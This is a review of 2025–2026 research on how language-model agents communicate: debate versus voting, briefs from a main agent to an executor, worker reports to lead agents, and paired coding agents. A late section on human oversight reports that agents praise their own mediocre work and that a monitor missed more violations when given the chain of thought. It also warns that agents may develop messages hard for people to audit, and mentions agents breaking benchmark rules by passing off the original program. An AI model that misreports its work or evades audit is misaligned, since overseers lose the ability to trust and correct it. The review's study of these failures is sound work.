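A majority vote over the answers of several agents that never communicate (also called self-consistency) can be more accurate than one agent's answer. Debate adds messages between the agents, so testing whether those messages help requires comparing debate with a majority vote, preferably one that uses as much computation.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five agents. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote over the agents' first answers 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote also took less computation, because each agent answered only once.

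Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. An agent has some number of points for each possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. When it reads the other agents' responses, it adds one point for each answer they gave. Suppose an agent has three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that it is right 60% of the time. A peer with the same beliefs also gives the right answer 60% of the time. After reading one response from that peer, the agent's expected share for the right answer is

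(3 + 0.6) / (5 + 1) = 0.6

which is what it was before. If *p*ₜ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*, then on average

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything up to round *t*] = *p*ₜ

A process with this property is called a martingale. A debate may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but these shifts cancel out on average. By contrast, a vote turns a small lead for the right answer into a large one as the number of agents grows.

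This argument's weak point is its assumption that every response adds one point for its answer, however good its reasoning. A receiver that found correct arguments more convincing than incorrect ones would drift towards the right answer. The MedQA counts above suggest a modest drift of this kind, since receivers that read the full text moved to a right answer in 93 cases and away from one in 67, with the same number of opportunities for each. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate can beat a majority vote. The two theorems make different assumptions about how agents respond to what they read, so experiments are needed to find out which is closer to real models.

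The broadest recent evidence against debate comes from *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), which tested 23 open models and compared a three-round debate among three agents against a vote over nine independent answers. On four automatically scored tests, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because the agents reread each other's responses in every round.

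The agents corrected each other, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2% in a set of mixed teams, and further rounds added nothing. But the same number of independent answers corrected errors at least as well. Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that had made debate look worse than it was. Long transcripts had overflowed the models' context windows without warning, so agents missed part of what they were supposed to read. Fixing this turned debate's 1.8-point deficit into a tie.

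By contrast, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found an advantage for debate with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and allowed each method up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. A single answer was correct 64.3% of the time. The best results were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents, in which models read several proposed solutions and write a combined one. More debate rounds did not reliably help here either.

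In that study, debate answered 13 more questions out of 1,000 correctly than voting did, but the researchers picked the best of several configurations for each method, so the lead may be partly luck. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found only a slight average advantage for debate at matched computation, with many gains and losses cancelling out. When all the agents run on the same model, debate seems to improve accuracy by at most a percentage point or two over voting. The mixture-of-agents result is better evidence that reasoning is useful to a receiver, because a model that reads whole solutions can combine parts of them, while a vote only counts their final answers.

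### A stronger peer

Teams of different models might be expected to do better, since each may know things the others don't. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 such teams, and debate scored 1.04 points lower than a vote over answers from the same models. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, found large gains from mixed teams, but traced most of them to one strong member. They placed a different model alongside two copies of a receiver and measured how much more the receivers improved than they did in a team of three identical copies. The gain after the first exchange was roughly

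gain ≈ κ × (peer's accuracy − receiver's accuracy) × reception

Reception is the share of cases in which a wrong receiver becomes right when the peer was right at first, and κ is a fitted constant close to 1. If the peer is less accurate than the receiver, the formula sets the peer's advantage to zero.

The formula fits nine combinations of models and tests almost perfectly, though partly because reception and gain both depend on the same revised answers. A better test kept Qwen-7B as the receiver and changed its peer. Gemma-3-12B was 9.1 points more accurate than Qwen-7B and raised Qwen-7B's accuracy by 7.9 points. GPT-OSS-120B was 21.5 points more accurate and raised it by 16.9. Reception was about 61% with either peer, so the gain was larger with GPT-OSS-120B because it gave Qwen-7B more right answers to adopt.

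When Nilayam and colleagues reversed the roles and gave Gemma-3-12B the weaker Qwen-7B as a peer on MuSiQue, reception was still 62.5%. The weaker model's messages fixed many errors but introduced nearly as many, for a net gain of 1.2 points. In all five settings where the comparison was possible, the team's best accuracy was no higher than its most influential member's. The stronger model's messages were load-bearing for the weaker receivers, but a developer could have got the same accuracy by using the stronger model alone.

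The case for exchanging messages is clearer when one agent has seen something that the other hasn't. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which two models argued about an article in front of a judge who couldn't read it. In these experiments, debate produced better answers than asking the judge directly, but results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no extra information.

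## Briefings to an agent that sees only part of the context

A main agent may search a whole code repository, run the failing tests and read the results, then give the next step to an executor that has seen almost none of this. The executor relies on a brief, which is a short message with its instructions and any background the main agent chooses to include.

Developers can avoid briefs by giving an agent the full context. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a main agent in Claude Code can start a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation, instead of an ordinary subagent. The fork loses no information, but it has to process all the text and find the relevant part itself. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that uses briefs instead. Its agents write computer-checked proofs, and the main agent can attach files to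 its instructions, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples.

### Gain minus burden

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, judge a brief only by the executor's next decision. They define an action-sufficient target as what the executor must learn, beyond what it can already see, to choose its next action as well as it could if it knew everything the main agent knows. In their experiments, the target consists of the thing to act on, such as a file or a tool, and the type of action, such as reading or editing. The reasons for choosing a file are not part of the target, so they are decorative for that step if the executor would follow the instruction without them.

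The value of a brief is the executor's error rate without it minus its error rate with it. Xie and colleagues split this value in two:

value = gain − burden

The gain is how much the brief would reduce the errors of the best possible reader with the same limits as the executor. The burden, called the protocol tax, is how much further the executor falls behind that reader once both have the brief. In an invented example, the brief lowers the executor's error rate from 40% to 35% and would lower the best reader's from 30% to 10%. The gain is 20 percentage points. The executor's gap to the best reader grows from 10 points to 25, so the burden is 15 points. The value of the brief is the gain minus the burden, or 5 points.

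The equation is true by definition. The experiments measure only the value, because the best reader's error rate is unknown. The best reader can always ignore a brief, so the gain is never negative and the split counts all harm as burden. Burden therefore includes the effects of excess length and awkward wording, as well as the errors an executor makes by following bad instructions.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between a brief and the full context:

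advantage of the brief = burden saved − information omitted − loss of readability

The omitted information is the kind of loss Ao and colleagues measured in their chains of agents. The last term measures how much harder the brief is for this executor to use than the full context, and it is negative if the brief is easier.

### Three places to lose content

Useful content can disappear at three points between the main agent's context and the executor's action. The main agent may not write it down, the executor may not take it up, or the executor may take it up and still not act on it. Xie and colleagues call these losses externalization, absorption and action closure, and they prove that the three add up to the total:

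total loss = not written + not taken up + not acted on

Each term is an amount of information about the target, and none can be negative because a later stage cannot restore information that an earlier one lost. The proof assumes that the executor first forms an internal idea of the target and then chooses its action from that idea and its own view of the task.

A brief can therefore fail even if the main agent has left nothing out. Xie and colleagues call a brief Bayes-sufficient if it keeps everything in the context that bears on the target, so that an ideal reader would lose nothing by reading only the brief. They prove that a limited reader can make no mistakes with the full context but do hardly better than a coin toss with such a brief.

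Their proof uses a very simple reader. Suppose the context contains a number from 0 to 7 and many irrelevant details, and the executor must decide whether the number is at least 4. All it can do is compare the number it sees with one fixed cutoff. The brief drops the irrelevant details but also renumbers:

| Number in the context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
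| Number in the brief | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Right answer | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the original numbers, a cutoff at 4 is always right. In the brief, the right answer is "yes" for odd numbers and "no" for even ones. A reader that could tell odd from even would still be right every time, but the best single cutoff gets three of the eight cases wrong. The best cutoff's error rate approaches 50% as the list gets longer.

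Language models can tell odd from even, so the theorem does not show how often real briefs fail in this way. To find out, Xie and colleagues kept the main agent's recommendations the same but replaced the clear field names and action words with indirect labels. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on a customer-service test, by 6.0 and 3.5 points on two others, and not at all on a test of function calls. These results show that the form of a brief matters to real executors, though the drops are far smaller than in the theorem's worst case.

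### Opposite results from the same kind of brief

In the main experiments, the executor was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and the main agent was the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. The executor saw either its own narrow view alone, that view plus the main agent's full context, or that view plus a brief of at most 128 tokens. A step counted as correct only if the executor chose both the right target and the right type of action.

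| Test | Steps | Own view only | Full context | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (bugs in large code repositories) | 480 | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| RepoBench (code completion) | 480 | 64.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| ToolSandbox (an assistant with tools) | 72 | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 100 | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 72 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% |

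On ContextBench, the executor often could not tell from its own view which file contained the fault. One bug made the web framework Django crash when it deleted certain records. Working alone, the executor chose to edit base.py, which was plausible but wrong. The main agent had seen more of the code and met this information need by naming deletion.py in its brief, and the executor then chose that file. In a larger comparison of 2,390 steps, briefs corrected 499 wrong choices and changed 90 right ones to wrong ones.

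The full context more than halved the executor's accuracy, even though it contained the same information. Length alone does not explain the drop, because the pattern was the same on 100 steps with relatively short inputs (61% alone, 28% with the full context and 79% with a brief). Nor is the drop common to all language models, since GPT-5.4 improved from 60.0% to 77.7% with the full context, and to 85.3% with a brief from another copy of itself.

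On ToolSandbox, the small Qwen executor got 64 of 72 steps right without a brief and 47 with one. It could usually see what it needed, so a brief added little and could easily mislead it. In one case, a user asked for the current temperature, and the executor correctly chose the weather tool. The main agent wrote that this tool had already run and that the next step was to read the messages. The executor switched to reading the messages, which was scored as an error. That scoring is debatable, since the weather tool had run one step earlier.

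The executor rarely departed from its briefs. In 404 ContextBench steps whose briefs had reached the length limit, it followed both the recommended target and action 402 times. Such an executor will be about as accurate as the main agent's recommendations, which helps if those recommendations are better than its own choices and hurts if they aren't. On ToolSandbox they apparently weren't better, since the 80B model was right only 26% of the time when it acted as the executor with the full context.

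The harm disappeared with a better main agent. GPT-5.4 was right on every ToolSandbox step when it had the full context, and its briefs raised the accuracy of six OpenAI executors from 65–80% to at least 99%. Three of those executors did badly with the Qwen model's briefs. Xie and colleagues tested these three on 20 difficult steps, selected partly because the Qwen briefs had failed there. The executors were right 88% of the time after seeing the first four tokens of a brief and 25% after seeing up to 128.

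So the brief was load-bearing on ContextBench because the executor lacked a fact that the main agent had. On ToolSandbox the executor already had most of what it needed, and it replaced right answers with the main agent's wrong ones, much as the receivers of wrong peer answers did in the previous section. The ToolSandbox result is fragile, though. In a larger run of 720 attempts per condition, the executor was right 711 times without a brief and 710 times with one. When Xie and colleagues rewrote the prompts and limited briefs to 32 tokens, accuracy was 100% on ToolSandbox and 83.3% on ContextBench. None of these tests included a brief about another task, so they cannot fully separate the effect of a brief's content from the effect of receiving any brief. However, the executor's tendency to follow the briefs suggests that the content was responsible.

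Across 41 combinations of models and tests, upgrading the main agent tended to help executors that were right less than about 63% of the time on their own, and to hurt those above that level. Xie and colleagues also built a rule that decides at each step whether to send a brief, the full context or nothing. On 300 ContextBench steps, the rule reached 73.7%, compared with 65.0% for never sending a brief and 78.7% for always sending one, and it used 46% fewer tokens than always sending one. Removing the estimate of burden from the rule changed none of its 300 decisions. Burden is useful for describing why a brief failed, but here estimating it did not help predict which briefs would fail.

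### The same brief for different executors

To separate the main agent's omissions from the executor's failures, Xie and colleagues gave identical ContextBench briefs, written by DeepSeek-V3.1, to eight executors. Any difference in the results then has to come from how the executors used them. Four of the eight show the range:

| Executor | Right file | Right action, if the file was right | Both right |
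|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 98.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 98.9% | 72.8% |
| GLM-5 | 74.1% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 61.3% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The columns cover slightly different sets of steps, so the product of the first two does not exactly equal the third. GLM-5 chose the right file slightly more often than the small Qwen model, but its overall score was about half as high. Most of its loss was of the third kind, in which the executor takes up the content but doesn't act on it.

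One recorded case makes this loss look less serious. The main agent briefed the executor to edit a particular file in Astropy, an astronomy library, to fix a bug. Qwen3.5-9B's next step was to edit the file, while GLM-5's was to read the current code in the same file before making the fix, as many programmers would. The scoring covers only the next step, so it doesn't show that GLM-5 would have failed to fix the bug. An executor that reads the file before editing it also has a chance to notice a wrong brief.

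The scoring has a similar effect on SWE-bench Lite, a test based on real software bugs. Without a brief, the Qwen executor named the right file on about 90% of steps but scored zero in the main run, because it chose to read files or run tests when only an edit counted as correct. With a brief it scored 52%, so by this measure the load-bearing part of the brief was little more than the instruction to edit.

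### Results without their context

An executor that only has to carry out an order may need no more than a file name and a verb. An agent that has to continue someone else's reasoning needs more, as Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, found when they removed parts of messages. They gave two copies of Qwen3-8B questions from HotpotQA, each with ten paragraphs of text. Two paragraphs were relevant, and each agent received one of these and four irrelevant ones. The agents then took turns writing messages with three fields:

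- Action: what the sender has done, or what the receiver should do next.
- State: the evidence or observation behind the message.
- Result: what the sender found or produced.

One example question is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. In the action field, the sender asks for the founding year of *First for Women*. In the state field, it quotes a sentence that dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844. In the result field, it reports 1844 and notes that it still needs the other date. The whole message has about 40 tokens.

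Huang and colleagues scored the agents' answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Fields in the message | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Action, state and result | 69.9 | 6,704 |
| State and result | 64.9 | 6,826 |
| Action and result | 65.2 | 6,741 |
| Result only | 64.3 | 7,571 |

When messages contained only the result, the agents scored 5.6 points lower and used 12.9% more tokens, even though the messages were shorter. Huang and colleagues suggest that an unsupported result is ambiguous to the receiver. Removing either the action or the state hurt performance almost as much as removing both, so a result seems much less useful when the receiver lacks either the request or the evidence that goes with it. The experiment had no condition without messages, so it does not show how much the result alone contributed.

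In the peer-answer experiments, where a single letter accounted for most of the improvement, the receiver had the whole question and needed only a candidate answer. Here "1844" is only one of the facts needed, and the receiver has to know what to combine it with. The surrounding system can sometimes supply that knowledge. When Huang and colleagues compared ways of passing on an agent's output, sending only the conclusion worked fairly well in a fixed sequence of planner, critic, refiner and solver, where each agent knew from its role how to use the text. It worked much less well when the evidence was divided.

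As in the parity example, the receiver can't check what it is told, because a made-up quotation about *Arthur's Magazine* would look just like a real one.

Huang and colleagues also tried their format on two coding systems, in which an agent's earlier output becomes part of the context for its later steps. The agent had to write a short summary before each tool call, and a program then deleted the rest of its prose from the history but kept the tool calls and results. One system, OpenHands, solved 115 of 500 software problems instead of 97. The other, SWE-agent, solved 121 instead of 128 but used half the input tokens. So most of the deleted prose was probably decorative for the later steps, at least when a summary replaced it.

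### A missing field name

A brief can also fail because of one missing word. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models build AI agents for businesses. An orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and leaves the programming to a sub-agent, which sees only the orchestrator's instructions. The orchestrator's own instructions explained that documents would arrive with three fields, file_type, file_name and file_data, and that file_data would contain the encoded document.

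In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce an agent that checks contracts against company policy. The orchestrator told the sub-agent that the input might include files and that "The document text is whatever is in the input", but it did not give the field name, file_data. The sub-agent guessed, and wrote code that looked for the document under content, data and b64. The finished agent therefore never saw the contracts, and it scored 0.37 out of 1. In another build of the same task, the orchestrator told the sub-agent to "base64-decode its file data", and the finished agent scored 0.50.

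This is a loss of the first kind, because the main agent had the content and did not write it down. Better programming could not have made up for the omission, since a programmer cannot deduce an arbitrary name. The orchestrator's guidelines may have contributed. They called for relevant context but left implementation details to the sub-agent, and a field name can easily look like an implementation detail. As in the hidden-profile discussions, the sender had the decisive fact and apparently did not realise that the receiver lacked it.

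Srivastava and colleagues searched 292 builds by seven models for such cases. In 29 of them (9.9%), the orchestrator knew the field name but never passed it on. Twenty-four of these were among the 42 builds of the contract checker. The true rate of lost context is probably higher, because a search for exact names cannot detect an omitted business rule or customer request. Contract checkers with this fault averaged a score of 0.18 and the others 0.44, but weaker models made the mistake more often, so some of the difference reflects their weaker work in general. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never omitted the field name in 18 relevant builds each, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each omitted it in four.

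Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always read the documents when they worked in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding tools, where the same agent read the interface description and wrote the code. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the sub-agent the interface description as a file. This is more reliable than a general rule such as the requirement in *MS-Eval* (2026) that every prompt to a sub-agent be self-contained, because the orchestrator no longer has to judge which details the sub-agent lacks.

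Main agents can also cause errors by adding to a brief. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for facts such as the release years of books. Either a single agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator without web access delegated every search to executors. The orchestrator could have copied each question into a brief. On facts from before the models' training ended, both arrangements were right 77% of the time. On newer facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time and the orchestrator 66%.

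The orchestrators often added details from memory, and these were often wrong on recent topics. One orchestrator assumed that *The Calamity Club*, a new novel, was a film, and asked its executor for the release year of the most notable film with that title. Bad briefs account for only part of the gap, because executors also left out information when they reported back. One executor did not report that a website had blocked it, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block.

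## Worker messages to a lead agent in software teams

After a lead agent delegates work, it needs to find out what its workers did. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere built teams in which a lead directs several workers. Giving the agents a tool for messaging each other during the work did not improve the results, but some of the reports that workers sent at the end of their assignments were among the most valuable parts of the system.

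Most of the experiments used ProgramBench, a set of 200 programs that agents must rebuild without seeing the source code. The programs range from small command-line utilities to the video software FFmpeg. Agents get each finished program and its documentation. They may run the program with any input, but may not decompile it or look for its source code. Hidden tests then check whether the rebuilt program behaves like the original.

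The lead divides the task and writes an assignment for each worker. A worker sees its assignment, but not the full task description or the other workers' conversations. When a worker finishes, the system passes its last message to the lead. All the agents share one workspace, so the lead can also open any file a worker has changed.

Samway and colleagues mainly used three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family: Sol (the strongest), Terra and Luna. Luna's tokens cost roughly a twentieth as much as Sol's. Some leads got brief instructions on how to delegate, while others got detailed instructions to plan, implement and verify, using workers at each stage.

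### Messages during the work

In the messaging experiment, every agent could send text to any other agent that was still running. The researchers compared these teams with the same teams without the tool. This is a form of message removal, but it removes only the messages sent during the work, because the lead got each worker's final report either way. The results with detailed instructions were:

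| Lead and workers | Worker to lead, per task | Lead to worker, per task | Worker to worker, per task | Rejected worker calls | Change in score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | 14.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1% | +0.4 |
| Sol and Luna | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 55% | −1.3 |
| Terra and Terra | 11.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0% | −1.4 |
| Terra and Luna | 12.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 50% | −3.5 |
| Luna and Luna | 10.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% | −7.1 |

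In the all-Sol teams, 84% of the messages went from workers to the lead. The 95% interval for these teams' change in score runs from −0.8 to +1.6 points, so any benefit was small. Stronger models wrote more. With brief instructions, teams of each model sent seven to nine messages per task, but Sol's messages totaled 13,700 characters and Luna's totaled 4,000. Sol's longer messages did not raise its score, while the all-Luna teams lost 4.4 points with brief instructions and 7.1 with detailed ones.

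Samway and colleagues conclude that the tool mostly carried status reports to a lead that already receives each worker's outcome. The timing supports this. With brief instructions, the median message from a Sol worker to its lead came 82% of the way through the worker's run, shortly before the final report. With detailed instructions, the median was 61%, and the messages included interim findings, failed checks and questions. Many of these must have been new to the lead, but getting them early helps only if the lead can make better use of them then than after the final report.

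The workers' final results did matter. When leads with brief instructions could keep working while their workers ran, they often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. All-Sol teams scored about 6 points lower in this setup than when the lead had to wait. Some of that loss probably came from unfinished code rather than missing reports.

A few of the messages sent during the work also met a real need. The workers' most common question was where to find the original program, because a worker that compiled its own version could overwrite the copy in the workspace. Only the lead had read the task description, which mentions a second copy in another folder. The lead could have put this location in the assignment, as with the missing field name in the contract checker. Sol leads answered 74% of their workers' questions, typically within seconds. The experiment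 tested all the messages together, so it can't show how much these answers helped. Their benefit may have been too small to notice, or the distraction of the other messages may have cancelled it out.

The reason messages hurt the Luna teams is less clear. The system rejected about half of the messages Luna workers tried to send, usually because the worker had used the wrong name for a setting or addressed an agent that didn't exist. Rejections can't fully explain the loss, because Luna workers had just as many under a Sol lead, and that team lost only 1.3 points. Among teams with Luna workers, the loss grew as the lead got weaker. Weaker leads may be more easily distracted by reports they don't need, but the study did not test this.

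Workers hardly ever wrote to each other. An extra instruction to treat the other agents as collaborators raised the number of such messages in all-Sol teams only from 0.7 to 1.0 per task. Samway and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the task is small enough for the lead to keep track of the whole program. On a project too large for one agent to follow, workers might have more to tell each other.

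### Reports from planners

In another set of experiments, the lead used workers for only one stage and did the rest itself. The scores below are for Sol leads that could keep working while their workers ran, and the costs are per task.

| Where the lead used workers | Score, Sol workers | Cost | Score, Luna workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 63.6 | $1.24 | 60.5 | $0.50 |
| Implementation | 59.3 | $0.84 | 56.3 | $0.45 |
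| Verification | 59.1 | $1.15 | 58.1 | $0.48 |
| All three | 63.2 | $2.55 | 58.1 | $0.72 |

A single Sol agent with similar instructions scored 57.7 and cost $0.38. A team whose Sol workers only planned scored about the same as a team with workers at all three stages, and cost half as much. Even planners running Luna, a much weaker model, helped the team, but Luna implementers made it slightly worse than Sol alone.

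Planners ran the original program on different inputs and reported how it behaved. Under the lead's instructions, they were not supposed to edit any files, so their findings reached the lead almost entirely through their reports. Implementers, by contrast, mainly produce code, which the lead can read in the workspace even if their reports describe it poorly.

To test how far this benefit goes, the researchers gave a Sol lead a fixed number of Luna workers as planners, with one run for each team size. Increasing the planners from two to sixteen raised the score by 2.2 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.5. The sixteen-planner team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team that cost more than three times as much. Each planner ran the original program about seven times at every team size, so the total rose from 15 program runs to 109. The planners' reports grew from 17,000 to 75,000 characters,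 and the lead still wrote essentially all of the code.

Adding implementers or verifiers raised the score only up to four of either. Between four and sixteen, the score fell by 1.5 points for implementers and 1.1 for verifiers, but both intervals include zero. Extra implementers mostly divided the same plan into smaller pieces. Each ran the original program only about once, and Luna's share of the code edits rose from 54% to 85%. Each verifier also ran the program less often in larger teams. The score and the number of edits the lead made in response to verifiers' reports both peaked at four workers.

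The planners' reports therefore seem to have been load-bearing because they contained facts that the lead had not collected. The lead had the same program and could have run it to collect those facts itself, so unlike the manager in the parity example, it could also check what it was told. If a planner reported that a certain option printed an error, the lead could run the same command. The instructions encouraged such checks by telling the lead to treat reports as evidence rather than authority.

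It also means that the lead may not have needed other agents. Samway and colleagues did not test a single agent with a team's budget, so they can't rule out that Sol would have done as well if it had spent the extra money running the program itself. Using the receiver's own message as a control, as Zhang and Emu did for latent messages, would be useful here.

A smaller experiment on a different benchmark, Commit0-Lite, suggests that the value of a planner's report depends on what the lead already has. Agents in this benchmark rebuild Python libraries, but they start with the file layout, empty functions to fill in and the tests that the library must pass, so a planner has little left to discover. Planning was never clearly the best use of workers, while implementation was the best single stage in eight of ten settings. This evidence is weak because there were only 16 tasks and one run per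 setting, and Sol already had perfect scores on 12 of the tasks.

The same worker can send both load-bearing and decorative messages. In Sol teams that used workers at every stage, 38% to 48% of assignments went to a worker that had already done one. Such a worker might first report twenty facts about how the original program handles bad input, which the lead needs to write the code. Later it might report that its tests are nearly finished, a minute before the lead gets the results anyway.

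### Teams with no extra budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with teams given equal computation. An earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the details. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. In the centralised structure, which is closest to the Cohere teams, an orchestrator assigns work to sub-agents and combines their results. Averaged over six benchmarks, these teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%, but the teams took almost four times as many turns.

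The average combines very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One sub-agent could study news about a merger while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. A single agent went through these sources in turn and didn't get far into any of them. The orchestrator therefore received findings that a single agent with the same budget would probably have missed.

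On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, the success rate fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with a centralised team. One task was to craft a wall from a stone called diorite. The single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up a recipe is instantaneous, and every agent could already see the inventory. The first two agents' reports were therefore redundant, and they used up part of the budget that the team needed for the task itself.

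Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted a team's effect in 94% of the combinations they used to check it, drawn from two benchmarks. They call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. Sol scored 57.7 alone on ProgramBench and still gained from a team, but that team spent several times as much as the single agent. The two results don't conflict, because the rule applies to dividing a fixed budget, not to increasing it. The models also differ, since the newest ones that Kim and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

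Success reportedly levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, after which messages mostly repeat what the agents already know. That would fit the Cohere result, but the evidence for this plateau is thin. The analysis behind it uses a single message rate per team structure for all benchmarks, and only three of the structures involve messages between agents. In the main statistical model, the message rate had no detectable effect on success.

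### What developers report

Companies that run such systems describe both missing and unnecessary messages. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, and its systems let one Devin manage several others. In *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), Cognition's Walden Yan writes that managers wrongly assumed they shared information with the agents under them, and that those agents did not pass on discoveries their teammates needed. Yan thinks models have not been trained in settings that require this communication, and Cognition had to work on each problem separately. He also lists transferring context without overloading the receiver as an open problem.

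Yan says that teams work best when one agent does the writing and the others contribute intelligence. The planners in the Cohere study played the second role. In some cases the writer should not share its context. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes Devin proposes, and it works best when it has not seen the context in which Devin wrote them. Yan suggests that a reviewer without this background questions more of the code, and that a shorter context helps it notice details.

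Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search for different parts of an answer. When asked to name all the board members of a large group of technology companies, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while a single agent searched too slowly and failed. The subagents' lists were load-bearing. But early versions of the agents also distracted each other with excessive updates. For longer results, such as code or reports, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their work to a file and send the lead only a short reference to it. The lead can open the file if it needs the content, and no agent has to summarise the work.

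Cursor, which makes a coding tool, removed a layer of communication by dropping an integrator agent that its developers had added to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers. The integrator caused more bottlenecks than it solved, and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. According to The Decoder, a later Cursor system used expensive models to plan and cheap ones to write the code. The cheapest successful teams in the Cohere study did the reverse. The planners probably had different jobs. Cohere's planners collected facts for a strong lead that made the decisions, whereas a planner that decides how to divide a project is closer to a lead.

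These accounts come from companies describing their own products, mostly without controlled comparisons, so they are better evidence that a problem occurs than that a particular solution fixes it.

### Reports for a human reader

The Cohere experiment measured how well the finished program worked, not whether the workers' status reports were accurate. The scores can't show whether they were, because a false report that all tests have passed does no more harm than a true one if the lead ignores it and waits for the final result. There is some reason to doubt the reports, since Anthropic has found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre.

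The experiment also did not test whether the reports would help a person overseeing the team, whose needs may differ from the lead's. If a worker reports halfway through a run that it can't reproduce some behaviour, the message may be useless to a lead that will soon get the full results, but it could give a person time to stop an expensive run or correct a misunderstanding. A developer who removes these messages because they don't raise the score might lose that opportunity without noticing.

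A record of what agents do can matter a great deal to people even if the agents never read it. When users of Anthropic's research system complained that its agents were missing obvious information, the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools. Once they recorded the agents' actions in full, they could diagnose and fix the failures. That record was automatic, whereas a status report contains only what the worker selected, so it won't mention a failing search tool if the worker hasn't detected the failure.

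More text can also make oversight worse. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a monitor missed more violations after it received the agent's chain of thought. Human overseers may also have too many messages to read. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a Cursor system that coordinated thousands of agents and ran for a week, which is far more than anyone could follow message by message.

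ProgramBench would be convenient for testing whether status reports help overseers. Its rules forbid agents from passing off the original program as their own work, for example by writing a short script that runs it. Researchers could give one group of overseers the teams' actions and files, give another group the workers' messages as well, and ask both to predict which teams had broken the rules. Samway and colleagues did not evaluate safety, and they warn that agents may develop ways of communicating that are hard for people to audit.

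## Pairs of coding agents in separate workspaces

In the first large test of paired coding agents that edit separate copies of a program, the pairs did no better with messages than without them. One would expect the messages to be load-bearing, because these agents can't open each other's files and, when no lead coordinates them, have no other way to find out what the other is doing. In the Cohere teams, a lead that ignored a worker's messages could still open the worker's files.

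*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents the same version of an open-source program and asked each to add a different feature. The benchmark has 652 such tasks from 12 software libraries in four programming languages. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote solutions showing that one program can contain both features, but in 77% of the tasks their separate solutions for the two features conflicted.

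Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works in its own isolated copy of the program. Either agent can message the other at any time, and the message appears automatically in the receiver's next prompt. When both agents have finished, the benchmark merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, messages |
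|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
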